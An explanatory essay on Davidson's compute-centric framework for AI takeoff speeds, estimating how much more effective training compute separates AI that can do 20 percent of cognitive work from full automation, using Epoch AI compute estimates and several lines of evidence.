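# If AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work by the mid-2020s, when would full automation follow?

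## What do "20 percent" and "full automation" mean in these forecasts?

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how long AI would take to go from doing a sizeable part of the thinking that employers pay people to do to doing all of it. One way to estimate this is to work out how much more computation AI would need, then convert the difference into years. Developers train an AI system by running arithmetic operations on data, and systems trained with more operations have generally been able to do more. If AI needs more computation to take over all cognitive work than to take over 20 percent of it, the date of full automation depends on how far apart the two amounts are and how fast developers get from one to the other.

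This framing comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, coded his simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. It also built a public version, where anyone can change the assumptions and see how the dates change, and described it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

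### Counting computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. People write large totals in powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means a one followed by 26 zeros. Training compute is the total for a whole training run. If one AI chip does 1e14 operations a second, ten thousand of them running for 100 days do about 9e24. Epoch AI's *Estimation* also includes the compute used to train any earlier model that the new one builds on.

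Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress, along with better algorithms in the narrow sense. If a system took 1e24 FLOP to train in one year and an equally capable one took 2.5e23 FLOP two years later, algorithms became four times as efficient over those two years.

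Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms, so a run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 would count as 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. Readers need the base year to interpret a figure, and it varies between sources. Davidson's report uses 2020 FLOP, while Epoch AI's page on the interactive version refers to 2022 FLOP.

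An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which is about 2.5 OOMs. The unit is handy because you can combine factors by adding their OOMs, so ten times the spending and a hundred times the algorithmic efficiency make three OOMs.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson started from an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra used analogies with biological systems, together with trends in machine learning, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson kept that scale and marked a lower point on it, for weaker AI that could do only part of the work. He calls the ratio between the two points the effective FLOP gap. The rest is a division:

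years to cross the gap ≈ gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

The speed is the sum of three growth rates, because the effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the money spent on it, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. His full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example in which the weaker AI needs 1e30 FLOP and the complete version 1e36. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, while FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40 percent, all continuously compounded. The total is 110 percent, or about half an OOM a year, so six OOMs take about 13 years. He chose those numbers to show the method. In the simulation, the speed rises along the way because AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

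Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills are a landscape and advancing AI is a rising tide. Low ground such as arithmetic flooded long ago. In Davidson's version, the area of each patch of land is proportional to the economic value of the task, and the gap is the extra effective compute needed to go from flooding 20 percent of the land to flooding all of it.

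Davidson's framework depends heavily on the idea that AI progress can be measured on a single scale. He assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to reach full capability with 2020 methods, and that later algorithms only reduce the amount needed. He also assumes that capability rises smoothly with the inputs, though he gives about a 6 percent chance to a large jump somewhere around the human range. The framework does not treat data as a separate input, so if the last tasks to be automated are hard because nobody has good training data for them, a scale measured in FLOP will not capture the reason. Davidson lists this among the framework's limitations.

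### What AI can do, could take over, and has taken over

Open Philanthropy defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. That includes nearly all office work and a surprising amount of manual work. A plumber does cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, picking a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next, and only the purely physical part of the job is excluded.

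Davidson's test is whether AI can "readily" perform a task, meaning that it would be profitable for organisations to do the necessary engineering and rearranging of work, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could handle an insurer's claims only after the insurer spent three years rebuilding its records would fail this test.

He counts AI as able to automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the work. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

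The quantity condition hardly matters with Davidson's default numbers. AI that can do everything takes so much computation to train that, by the time anyone trains it, he expects there to be enough machines to run about 10 trillion copies. The condition matters more if full automation needs far less computation than Davidson thought, because such AI would then arrive while the world's stock of chips was still small. If the number of copies fell in proportion to the training requirement, cutting that requirement from 1e36 to 1e30 FLOP would cut 10 trillion copies to 10 million, which would not replace the world's office workers. The real drop would be less steep, because smaller systems would also need less computation to run.

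Both terms describe what AI could readily automate, whether or not it has been used to do so. A hospital may keep its medical secretaries because of regulation, caution or slowness, and their tasks still count. Likewise, "full automation" here means that AI could replace all human cognitive labour, even if most people are still working. Davidson distinguishes how fast capabilities grow from how fast their impact grows, and he mostly expects impact to come later. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulators and no wary customers to persuade. His main exception is superhuman AI, which might remove the remaining barriers and have much of its impact at once.

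So figures on how many firms use AI, or on economic growth, do not settle whether the 20 percent point has passed, because they reflect actual use, which can trail far behind what would be profitable. Nobody can directly observe a percentage defined by what AI could do. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that such measures risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". Two careful people can rate the same AI system at 5 percent and 20 percent, with no agreed measurement to settle the difference.

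### Twenty percent of what?

The percentage is a share of pay: each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020, divided by everything people earned that year. In an economy of two workers on 40-hour weeks, for example, a lawyer might earn $100 an hour and spend 10 hours drafting contracts, while a clerk earns $20 an hour and spends 30 hours entering data. Together they earn $4,800 a week. Drafting accounts for $1,000 of that, or about 21 percent, and data entry for $600, or 12.5 percent, even though data entry takes three times as many hours.

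If the weights were updated rather than fixed at 2020, the percentage could stay flat even as AI took over one task after another. Work that machines do tends to become cheap, so its share of the economy shrinks, and people move on to other tasks, some of them new. The drawback of fixed weights is that they describe an economy that is more out of date each year.

The 20 percent of tasks could be spread across nearly every job, rather than making up all the work in 20 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson's 2018 work, which Davidson cites, found that most occupations contain some tasks that machine learning could do, but few consist entirely of such tasks.

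Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent as a starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5 percent was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach it without AI being good at much else. At 50 percent, the world might already be changing beyond recognition, which would be too late to start measuring.

He also puts a dollar value on the 20 percent point. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that went to pay for labour, so 20 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year and 1 percent about $500 billion. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

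The $10 trillion figure is rough. Davidson notes that it is too high because many of the tasks have a physical component that AI would not take over. It is also too low, because AI would probably do more work than the people it replaced and would speed up investment and technology. His toy model of growth, which leaves out machines and buildings, gives a larger effect. If AI does 20 percent of tasks and all workers move to the other 80 percent, output rises by a quarter, and with a very large number of AI workers it could almost double. The $10 trillion is better read as what the tasks cost at existing wages than as a growth forecast. It also assumes that firms use AI wherever it is profitable, so measured output should not be expected to rise by that much as soon as AI can do 20 percent of tasks.

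### The dates as they stood in 2023

Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can perform every cognitive task would require 1e36 FLOP of effective compute with 2020 algorithms. He took the median from Cotra's report, 1e35, and added one order of magnitude because Cotra was forecasting something slightly easier. He put the gap between 20 percent and full automation at four orders of magnitude, though anything from about one to eight seemed plausible to him. That puts the 20 percent point at 1e32 FLOP. The largest training run he had for comparison, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3e24 FLOP, so by his estimate AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work was more than seven orders of magnitude away.

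With its default settings, the interactive version reached 20 percent around 2036 and full automation around 2040. Davidson's written summary gives 2044 for the same requirement and the same gap. The difference probably comes from an option that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer when in use. Davidson estimates that this option brings the date forward by about five years.

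He was not confident in any single set of inputs, so he also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought reasonable. The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10 percent chance that it would happen by 2029 and a 10 percent chance that it would not happen before 2100. (The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* that accompanies the interactive version gives a median of 2045, presumably from another run.) When he lowered the median full requirement from 1e36 to about 1e31, the median date moved up to 2033. The full requirement affected his results on the length of the transition more than any other input.

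If AI reached the 20 percent point around 2025, with the training runs of 2024 to 2026, it did so about eleven years earlier than the interactive default. If everything after that point kept its default spacing, full automation would arrive around 2029 instead of 2040. But the 1e32 requirement for 20 percent is a derived figure, which Davidson got by dividing the requirement for full automation by the gap between the two. Anyone who lowers it therefore has to say which of those two numbers was wrong. If the full requirement was too high, full automation moves closer as well. AI may instead have reached 20 percent early because the gap was too narrow, in which case it could still have most of the distance to full automation ahead of it.

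## What does it mean to put the 20 percent point at a training run of 1e26 FLOP?

The first training runs of about 1e26 FLOP took place in 2024 and 2025. Putting the 20 percent point there assumes that the resulting AI systems could readily have automated 20 percent of cognitive work. To compare this with Davidson's forecast, we need to know how large the runs were, which most developers keep secret. We also need to know how much algorithms had improved since 2020, because he forecasts in effective FLOP.

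### The runs near 1e26 FLOP

An early version of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no training run above 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass that mark in 2024 or 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. The table gives its estimates for the models closest to 1e26 FLOP or above it, with GPT-4 for comparison.

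| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6e26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5e26 (probably 5e25 to 2e26) | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4e25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2e25 | High precision, but preliminary |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0e25 | Speculative |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1e25 | Low precision |

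Grok-3 is the only one clearly above 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI could estimate its training compute fairly well from the training time, the hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is closer to an educated guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and smaller Anthropic model, probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI reasoned that Anthropic almost certainly trained Opus 4 at a larger scale.

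When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose training compute it knows and finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0e24 FLOP to train, and the method gave 4.6e24.

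Errors of that size matter little here, since a factor of 2.2 is only a third of an order of magnitude. A bigger problem is that the method infers compute from ability, while the claim that 1e26 FLOP was enough for 20 percent requires an estimate of compute that doesn't depend on ability. The method also tends to overestimate the compute used for newer models, because better algorithms get higher scores from the same compute.

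Outsiders can also put a model in the wrong compute class. Willison (2025) reproduces a correction from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.4e25 FLOP.

The largest known training run has hardly grown since Grok-3. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5e26 FLOP. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in scaling, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models is growing about fivefold a year.

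There are only outside guesses of the training compute for the newest models. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated about 1e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. The estimate assumes that a company could devote about 300 megawatts of computing, or 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to one run. If each chip can do 2e15 operations a second and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity, the total after three months is about 1.3e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for the 2026 generation. It counts 8-bit operations, which chips do faster than the 16-bit operations common in earlier runs, so some of the apparent growth in compute comes from lower precision.

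*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that two models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, used 10 to 25 times the training compute of GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is between 2e26 and 5e26 FLOP. So "a 1e26 run" is best read as a label for a generation of models whose largest training runs ranged from a little under 1e26 FLOP to perhaps 1e27.

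### What a FLOP count leaves out

Nearly all of the compute used to train a language model once went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a good deal for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that reinforcement learning for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 used a similar amount of compute to their pre-training. If so, an estimate that covers only pre-training misses about half of the compute used to train them.

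Doubling the FLOP count would be easier than working out how much a FLOP of reinforcement learning contributes. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got better results on useful tasks like coding and search. OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same extra training because this kind of training is hard to scale up and takes a lot of experimentation, which gets more expensive with larger models.

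A larger training run can also fail to produce a markedly better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had.

Davidson's framework can accommodate such cases because he treats every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. GPT-5 would count as having more effective compute than GPT-4.5, despite using fewer physical FLOP. The size of a training run alone therefore doesn't determine a model's position on his scale. Two runs of 1e26 FLOP in the same year may differ widely in effective compute, and only one of them might reach 20 percent.

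Compute spent at run time also makes training compute a less exact guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer, which raises their scores without any more training. Epoch AI therefore did not try to infer the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores.

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 economic model of automation, treats extra run-time compute as a substitute for extra training compute, at an exchange rate that users can change. If it takes 100 times as much run-time compute to match a tenfold increase in training compute, then a model trained with 1e26 FLOP performs like one trained with 1e27 FLOP when it uses 100 times as much compute at run time. GATE assigns a higher cost to tasks that depend on this extra run-time compute. So an AI system might pass a test of ability by using a great deal of run-time compute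 and still miss the 20 percent point, because it costs too much or there are too few chips to run enough copies.

### Converting to effective FLOP

If algorithmic efficiency doubles at a steady rate, the conversion from physical to effective FLOP is:

effective FLOP = physical FLOP × 2^(years since the base year ÷ doubling time in years)

Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which gives two doublings, or a fourfold gain, from 2020 to 2025. A run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 is then worth 4e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

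Davidson chose that rate to be cautious. The *AI and Efficiency* study, which the *Takeoff speeds report* uses as its main evidence, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance at recognising images halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Davidson assumed about half that speed, following Ajeya Cotra. She argued that researchers get quick, clear feedback on a standard image test and would be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for something nobody has done before, such as training transformative AI. Davidson added that progress may be fastest in the areas where people measure it. He also said the rate might be too low, because some algorithmic improvements seem to save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

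Later forecasts have often assumed faster progress, with efficiency tripling every year. Over five years, that multiplies efficiency by 243, so the same run would be equivalent to 2.4e28 FLOP. The table compares the results at these rates, and at a doubling every year, with the 1e32 FLOP that Davidson's defaults require for the 20 percent point.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | A 1e26 run in 2025, in 2020 FLOP | Shortfall from 1e32 |
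|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 4 times | 4e26 | 5.4 OOMs |
| Doubling every 16 months | 13 times | 1.3e27 | 4.9 OOMs |
| Doubling every year | 32 times | 3.2e27 | 4.5 OOMs |
| Tripling every year | 243 times | 2.4e28 | 3.6 OOMs |

The choice of rate changes the answer by a factor of about 60, far more than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of physical compute. But none of the rates brings the run near 1e32. Even a run of 1e27 physical FLOP in 2026, with efficiency tripling every year for six years, comes to 7.3e29, more than two orders of magnitude short. Adding another order of magnitude for long thinking at run time would still leave it about one order short. So anyone who thinks the models of these years could do 20 percent of cognitive work has to reject Davidson's default, whichever conversion they prefer.

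The best rate for this purpose is not obvious. Cotra's argument for caution was about a kind of AI that nobody had yet built, and it is weaker for models that already exist and for work such as programming, where developers can test the results quickly. That is some reason to use a faster rate for placing the models of 2025 and a slower one for full automation, but Davidson's scale has only one rate for both.

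The base year matters too. If efficiency triples every year, the 2025 run is equivalent to 2.4e28 in 2020 FLOP but only 2.7e27 in 2022 FLOP, the unit the interactive version uses. Comparing the smaller number with a requirement in 2020 FLOP would understate the run by a factor of nine.

### Davidson's judgement about 1e27

Davidson considered a training run 300 times as large as the largest run of the time, or roughly 1e27 effective FLOP. That is about as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He thought the resulting AI would still not be able to readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks.

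He used this judgement to limit the size of the effective FLOP gap. If full automation takes 1e36 and 1e27 is not enough for 20 percent, the gap must be less than nine orders of magnitude. The judgement was his view of what a somewhat larger language model could do, and he gave no calculation for it.

Developers have since built AI at around that level, so people can check Davidson's judgement. Whether putting the 20 percent point at a 1e26 FLOP run in 2025 contradicts him depends on how much more efficient algorithms became over the previous five years. With the tenfold gain in his own illustration, the run is worth exactly 1e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the gain was between fourfold and tenfold, the run was worth 1e27 or less, and calling the result 20 percent AI means that his judgement was wrong. If efficiency tripled every year, the run was worth about 24 times 1e27. He could then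 have been right that 1e27 was too little, but his default of 1e32 would still be thousands of times too high.

Davidson's judgement about 1e27 was about whether AI could *perform* the tasks. The 20 percent point also requires enough computing power to automate them, so placing it at 1e26 is a slightly stronger claim than saying he was wrong about 1e27.

### A forecast with numbers close to these

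At least one forecaster had similar numbers in mind before anyone had made a 1e26 FLOP training run. When the interactive model came out in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given Davidson comments on the report, published his preferred settings. He lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP, his median in 2021, when he wrote a story about how the next five years might go. He also optionally cut the gap between the 20 percent point and full automation from four orders of magnitude to two. With both changes, the 20 percent point is at 3e27 FLOP.

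Davidson chose a narrower gap because, if full automation takes less compute, the gap between 20 percent and full automation is probably smaller too. A more specific reason to narrow it is that, with a requirement of 3e29 FLOP, the default gap of 1e4 would have put the 20 percent point at 3e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 would then have been able to automate about a fifth of cognitive work in early 2023, when Davidson put the share below 1 percent.

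Kokotajlo also suggested doubling the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5. Each doubling of cumulative research spending would then double algorithmic efficiency 2.5 times, in line with the image-recognition data before Davidson halved the rate. If efficiency doubles every 16 months from 2020, a run in 2025 needs about 2.2e26 physical FLOP to reach Kokotajlo's 20 percent point. That amount is between Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3. If his numbers are in 2022 FLOP, as the interactive version implies, the run needs about 6e26, slightly more than Grok 4.

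With all three changes, AI in the model automates 4 percent of AI research and development tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and runaway progress follows in mid-2028. Davidson assumed that AI research would be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In one of his examples, AI has automated 40 percent of AI research tasks by the time it can do 20 percent of tasks in general. By that ratio, 32 percent of AI research in 2026 would correspond to about 16 percent of all cognitive work, so under Kokotajlo's settings AI would reach the general 20 percent point at the end of the 2024 to 2026 period or a little after.

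Kokotajlo published a forecast, and nobody appears to have since rated the models of 2024 to 2026 at 20 percent on Davidson's definition. Placing the 20 percent point at 1e26 FLOP is therefore a supposition. Someone could reject it and still think that Davidson's 1e32 is much too high. For instance, a 20 percent point at 1e30 would take only a hundredth of the effective compute that Davidson expected, although even a 1e27 run in 2026, with efficiency tripling every year, would not reach it.

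## How much more compute separates 20 percent from 100 percent?

Davidson could not directly measure the effective FLOP gap, so he looked for comparisons, such as how much language models had improved with scale and how ability varies with brain size. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each kind of evidence from 1 to 5, but Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude by judgement, without calculating an average.

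| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress within one domain, such as language or Go | about 5 | 3 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | about 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Brain size and ability in animals | about 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Tasks that need long training episodes | more than 5 | 2 |

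His shorter summary merges the two brain rows into a single estimate of about 2.

### Progress within one domain

GPT-3 had about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and people who tried both could see a large difference. Davidson guessed that once AI could do 20 percent of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them, a gap of about 5 OOMs. He lowered this to 4 because developers had since learned to get more out of each FLOP by training smaller models on more data. He then raised it back to 5 because cognitive work includes more than language.

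Later models allow a similar comparison. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's training compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, they had roughly 190 to 470 times its effective compute, which is about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. People who have used GPT-4 and its successors can only guess whether two more improvements like that one would take AI from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. At Davidson's slower rate of algorithmic progress, the increase in effective compute since GPT-4 is smaller, between 20 and 50 times.

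The estimate from the board game Go is smaller. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's Go program, so closing that gap would take four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Starting from players who are nearly good enough to earn money, it would take only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

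In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work objected to this whole line of evidence. The reviewer argued that AI had surpassed the best humans in some domains while it was useless in others, so the gap between weak and strong players in one domain is poor evidence of the gap between the easiest and hardest jobs. The objection seems decisive for Go, but it has less force for language models, because language tasks make up a good deal of office work.

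### Differences between domains

The reviewer wanted much more weight on how difficulty varies between domains, since that is what the gap is supposed to measure. Davidson's main source on this was Lukas Finnveden, who had extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of benchmarks. The easiest benchmark passes 90 percent about 4 orders of magnitude of compute before the hardest if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and about 5 before it if they follow an S-shaped curve.

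*Takeoff speeds report* adjusts this estimate several times. Leaving out a benchmark that closely resembles the models' own training task brings it to 4 OOMs, and more efficient training brings it to 3. Researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which narrows the range of difficulty. Nobody selects paid work that way, so Davidson adds 2 OOMs. Those 2 OOMs are a guess, and they make up a large part of the final 5.

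Some work is much easier for AI than other work, for many reasons. Some jobs produce plenty of examples to learn from. Some have answers that are easy to check, or are easier with a large memory. An assistant that drafts emails can also be useful despite making mistakes that would be unacceptable in a self-driving car.

The training method can add to the difference. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, learned largely through reinforcement learning. It had 139 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and took about 2e23 FLOP to train. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters but took only about 1e19 FLOP, some 4 OOMs less. The reviewer pointed out that if some valuable tasks need training like AlphaStar's, those 4 OOMs could add to the existing spread among language tasks, for a total of more than 8.

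More recent models have made the extra compute needed look smaller, at least for work on a computer. Reinforcement learning may have doubled the training compute of the leading models of late 2025, but doubling adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude. Tasks where each attempt takes weeks or happens in the physical world could still require far more.

The same models are also more evidence that some cognitive tasks are harder to automate than others. GPT-5's gains over GPT-4.5 included coding, which suits reinforcement learning because a program can run code and test whether it works. No similarly quick test can show whether a manager gave good advice or a negotiator got the best available deal. If training keeps improving AI faster at tasks that are easy to check, the gap in difficulty between the easiest and hardest parts of cognitive work will widen.

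### Brain size and ability

Davidson took studies of human brain volume to suggest that a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, so it would add roughly 110 points. He thought a rise in IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to go from 20 percent of cognitive work to 100 percent.

To turn this into training compute, he assumed that AI models benefit from size as brains do. Developers also train larger models on more data, so training compute grows with the square of model size. A model ten times larger therefore takes 100 times the compute, a gap of 2 OOMs. But people with bigger brains do not get more experience to learn from, so training compute may only need to rise in proportion to size. The gap would then be 1 OOM, and starting at an IQ of 70 and stopping at 125 would halve it again.

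Comparisons between species are even looser. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allowed another factor of three for better "software", which gives a gap of 1 to 2 OOMs. Comparing humans with rats gives 4 to 6 OOMs, assuming rats could have done 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

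All of these estimates treat intelligence as one quantity that rises in every domain at once. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that this makes the gap look too small, since a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do so mentally. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, larger primate brains would probably overtake humans at nearly everything at about the same time because they share our design, whereas AI would become useful in many domains long before it surpassed humans in all of them. AI has since developed much as the reviewer expected. The models of 2025 could write working programs and recall more facts than any one person, but they still failed at some things that most people find easy, so no single IQ score described them. This is a good reason to treat the brain estimates as a minimum for the gap.

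### Parts of jobs and long tasks

The compute gap may be smaller because it is hard to automate only part of a job. For example, giving a presentation involves finding material, planning, writing, checking and speaking. An AI system might be able to write the slides but need the plan in a special format, and preparing that could take longer than writing the slides by hand. Firms would then benefit little from AI until it could do nearly the whole job.

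Davidson illustrates the effect with 100 small tasks and a set of jobs that each require 90 of them. In this example, AI learns the tasks one at a time, in random order, and firms can't use it in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. On average, a job reaches that point when AI has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks. Firms use almost no AI in these jobs before then, and AI takes over nearly all the jobs completely by the time it has learned the last few tasks. The requirement that firms could adapt within a year strengthens the effect, because it rules out slow reorganisation around a partly capable system.

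Language models have weakened this argument. They accept ordinary documents and instructions, so a worker can hand over the first draft of a report or one function of a program without redesigning the job. That makes it easier to reach 20 percent with AI that is still far from capable of 100 percent, which widens the compute gap between the two. The argument still applies where handing over a task means giving the system access to old databases, or where checking its output takes as long as doing the work.

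The last piece of evidence comes from Cotra's idea of horizon length, which is roughly how much a model has to process before it is clear whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when the task is running a project. If each piece of training data takes that long to process, the compute needed for training rises in proportion. Going from 10 seconds to a month would then add about 5 OOMs, and going from a second to a year would add 7.5. Davidson expected the difference in horizon length between 20 percent AI and full automation to be less extreme than a second against a year, and he gave this evidence little weight because he was unsure how useful the concept was.

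Training compute has not risen in strict proportion to task length. If a model had to learn hour-long tasks from as many episodes as it had used for one-second tasks, training would take 3,600 times as much compute. Developers have instead added reinforcement learning to models that had mostly learned to predict text, and the resulting models can do hours of programming work.

AI systems that can do longer tasks have still been trained with much more compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares those lengths with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that systems trained with ten times the compute could do tasks about five times as long. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working month (about 167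 hours) would take 3.2 OOMs more physical compute.

That figure leaves out better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, for instance, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. If physical compute grew fivefold and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same trend implies 5.4 OOMs of effective compute to get from an hour to a month. If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years instead, it implies 3.8. Nobody knows whether AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work corresponds to hour-long tasks, or full automation to month-long ones. METR's tests also mostly involve software. But the result is close to Davidson's figure for long tasks, even though his explanation for it has not held up well.

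### Combining the estimates

Several of these numbers are minimums, and *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to averaging them. If brains show that the gap is at least 1 OOM and benchmarks show that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, and the lower minimum is no reason to reduce the estimate to 3. The reviewer concluded that Davidson might be underestimating the gap, but also thought full automation might come sooner than Davidson expected, because a new trick, such as a better way of getting models to reason step by step, could suddenly close most of the gap. Reasoning models have since made step-by-step reasoning routine and brought large gains, but not full automation.

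Davidson gave the highest weight, a 5, to the consideration that the gap has to fit between the compute already used to train AI and the full requirement. With a largest training run of 3e24 FLOP and a full requirement of 1e36, the gap could be no more than about 12 OOMs. He also estimated the 20 percent point by extrapolating two trends: the value of AI products was doubling about every two years, while the largest runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If a 3e24 run was enough for 1 percent of tasks, then 20 percent would take more than 3e28, and the gap would be at most 7.5 OOMs.

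He therefore varied his estimate of the gap with the amount of compute full automation requires. If it takes 1e30 FLOP, his best guess is only 2 to 3 OOMs. If it takes 1e38 or more, the differences between domains and the compute needed for long tasks matter more, and his guess is 5 to 6. His Monte Carlo analysis applies a similar restriction. It redraws the inputs whenever they imply that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

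The evidence since 2023 supports a gap somewhat above 4, perhaps 5, provided that the full requirement is high enough to allow a gap that large. The arguments for a narrow gap, based on brains and on the difficulty of partial automation, have weakened the most. The case for a very wide gap has also weakened, because adding reinforcement learning to language models turned out to take fairly little compute. A range of 1 to 8 still looks about right.

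### How the model fills in the other percentages

The simulation needs a compute requirement for every percentage, so the code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* derives the others from the full requirement and the gap. It starts from a number u, the seventh root of the gap, which means that multiplying seven u's together gives the whole gap. The requirement for a given share of tasks is then:

requirement = full requirement ÷ u^k

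The exponent k is 4 for 50 percent of tasks, 7 for 20 percent, 8.5 for 10 percent, 9.5 for 5 percent and 10.5 for 0 percent. If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), u is 10^(4/7), or about 3.7, and each increase of one in k corresponds to 0.57 OOMs.

| Share of cognitive tasks | k | Distance to 100 percent (OOMs) | Requirement if full automation takes 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1e36 |
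| 50% | 4 | 2.29 | 5.2e33 |
| 20% | 7 | 4.00 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 4.86 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5.43 | 3.7e30 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 6.00 | 1e30 |

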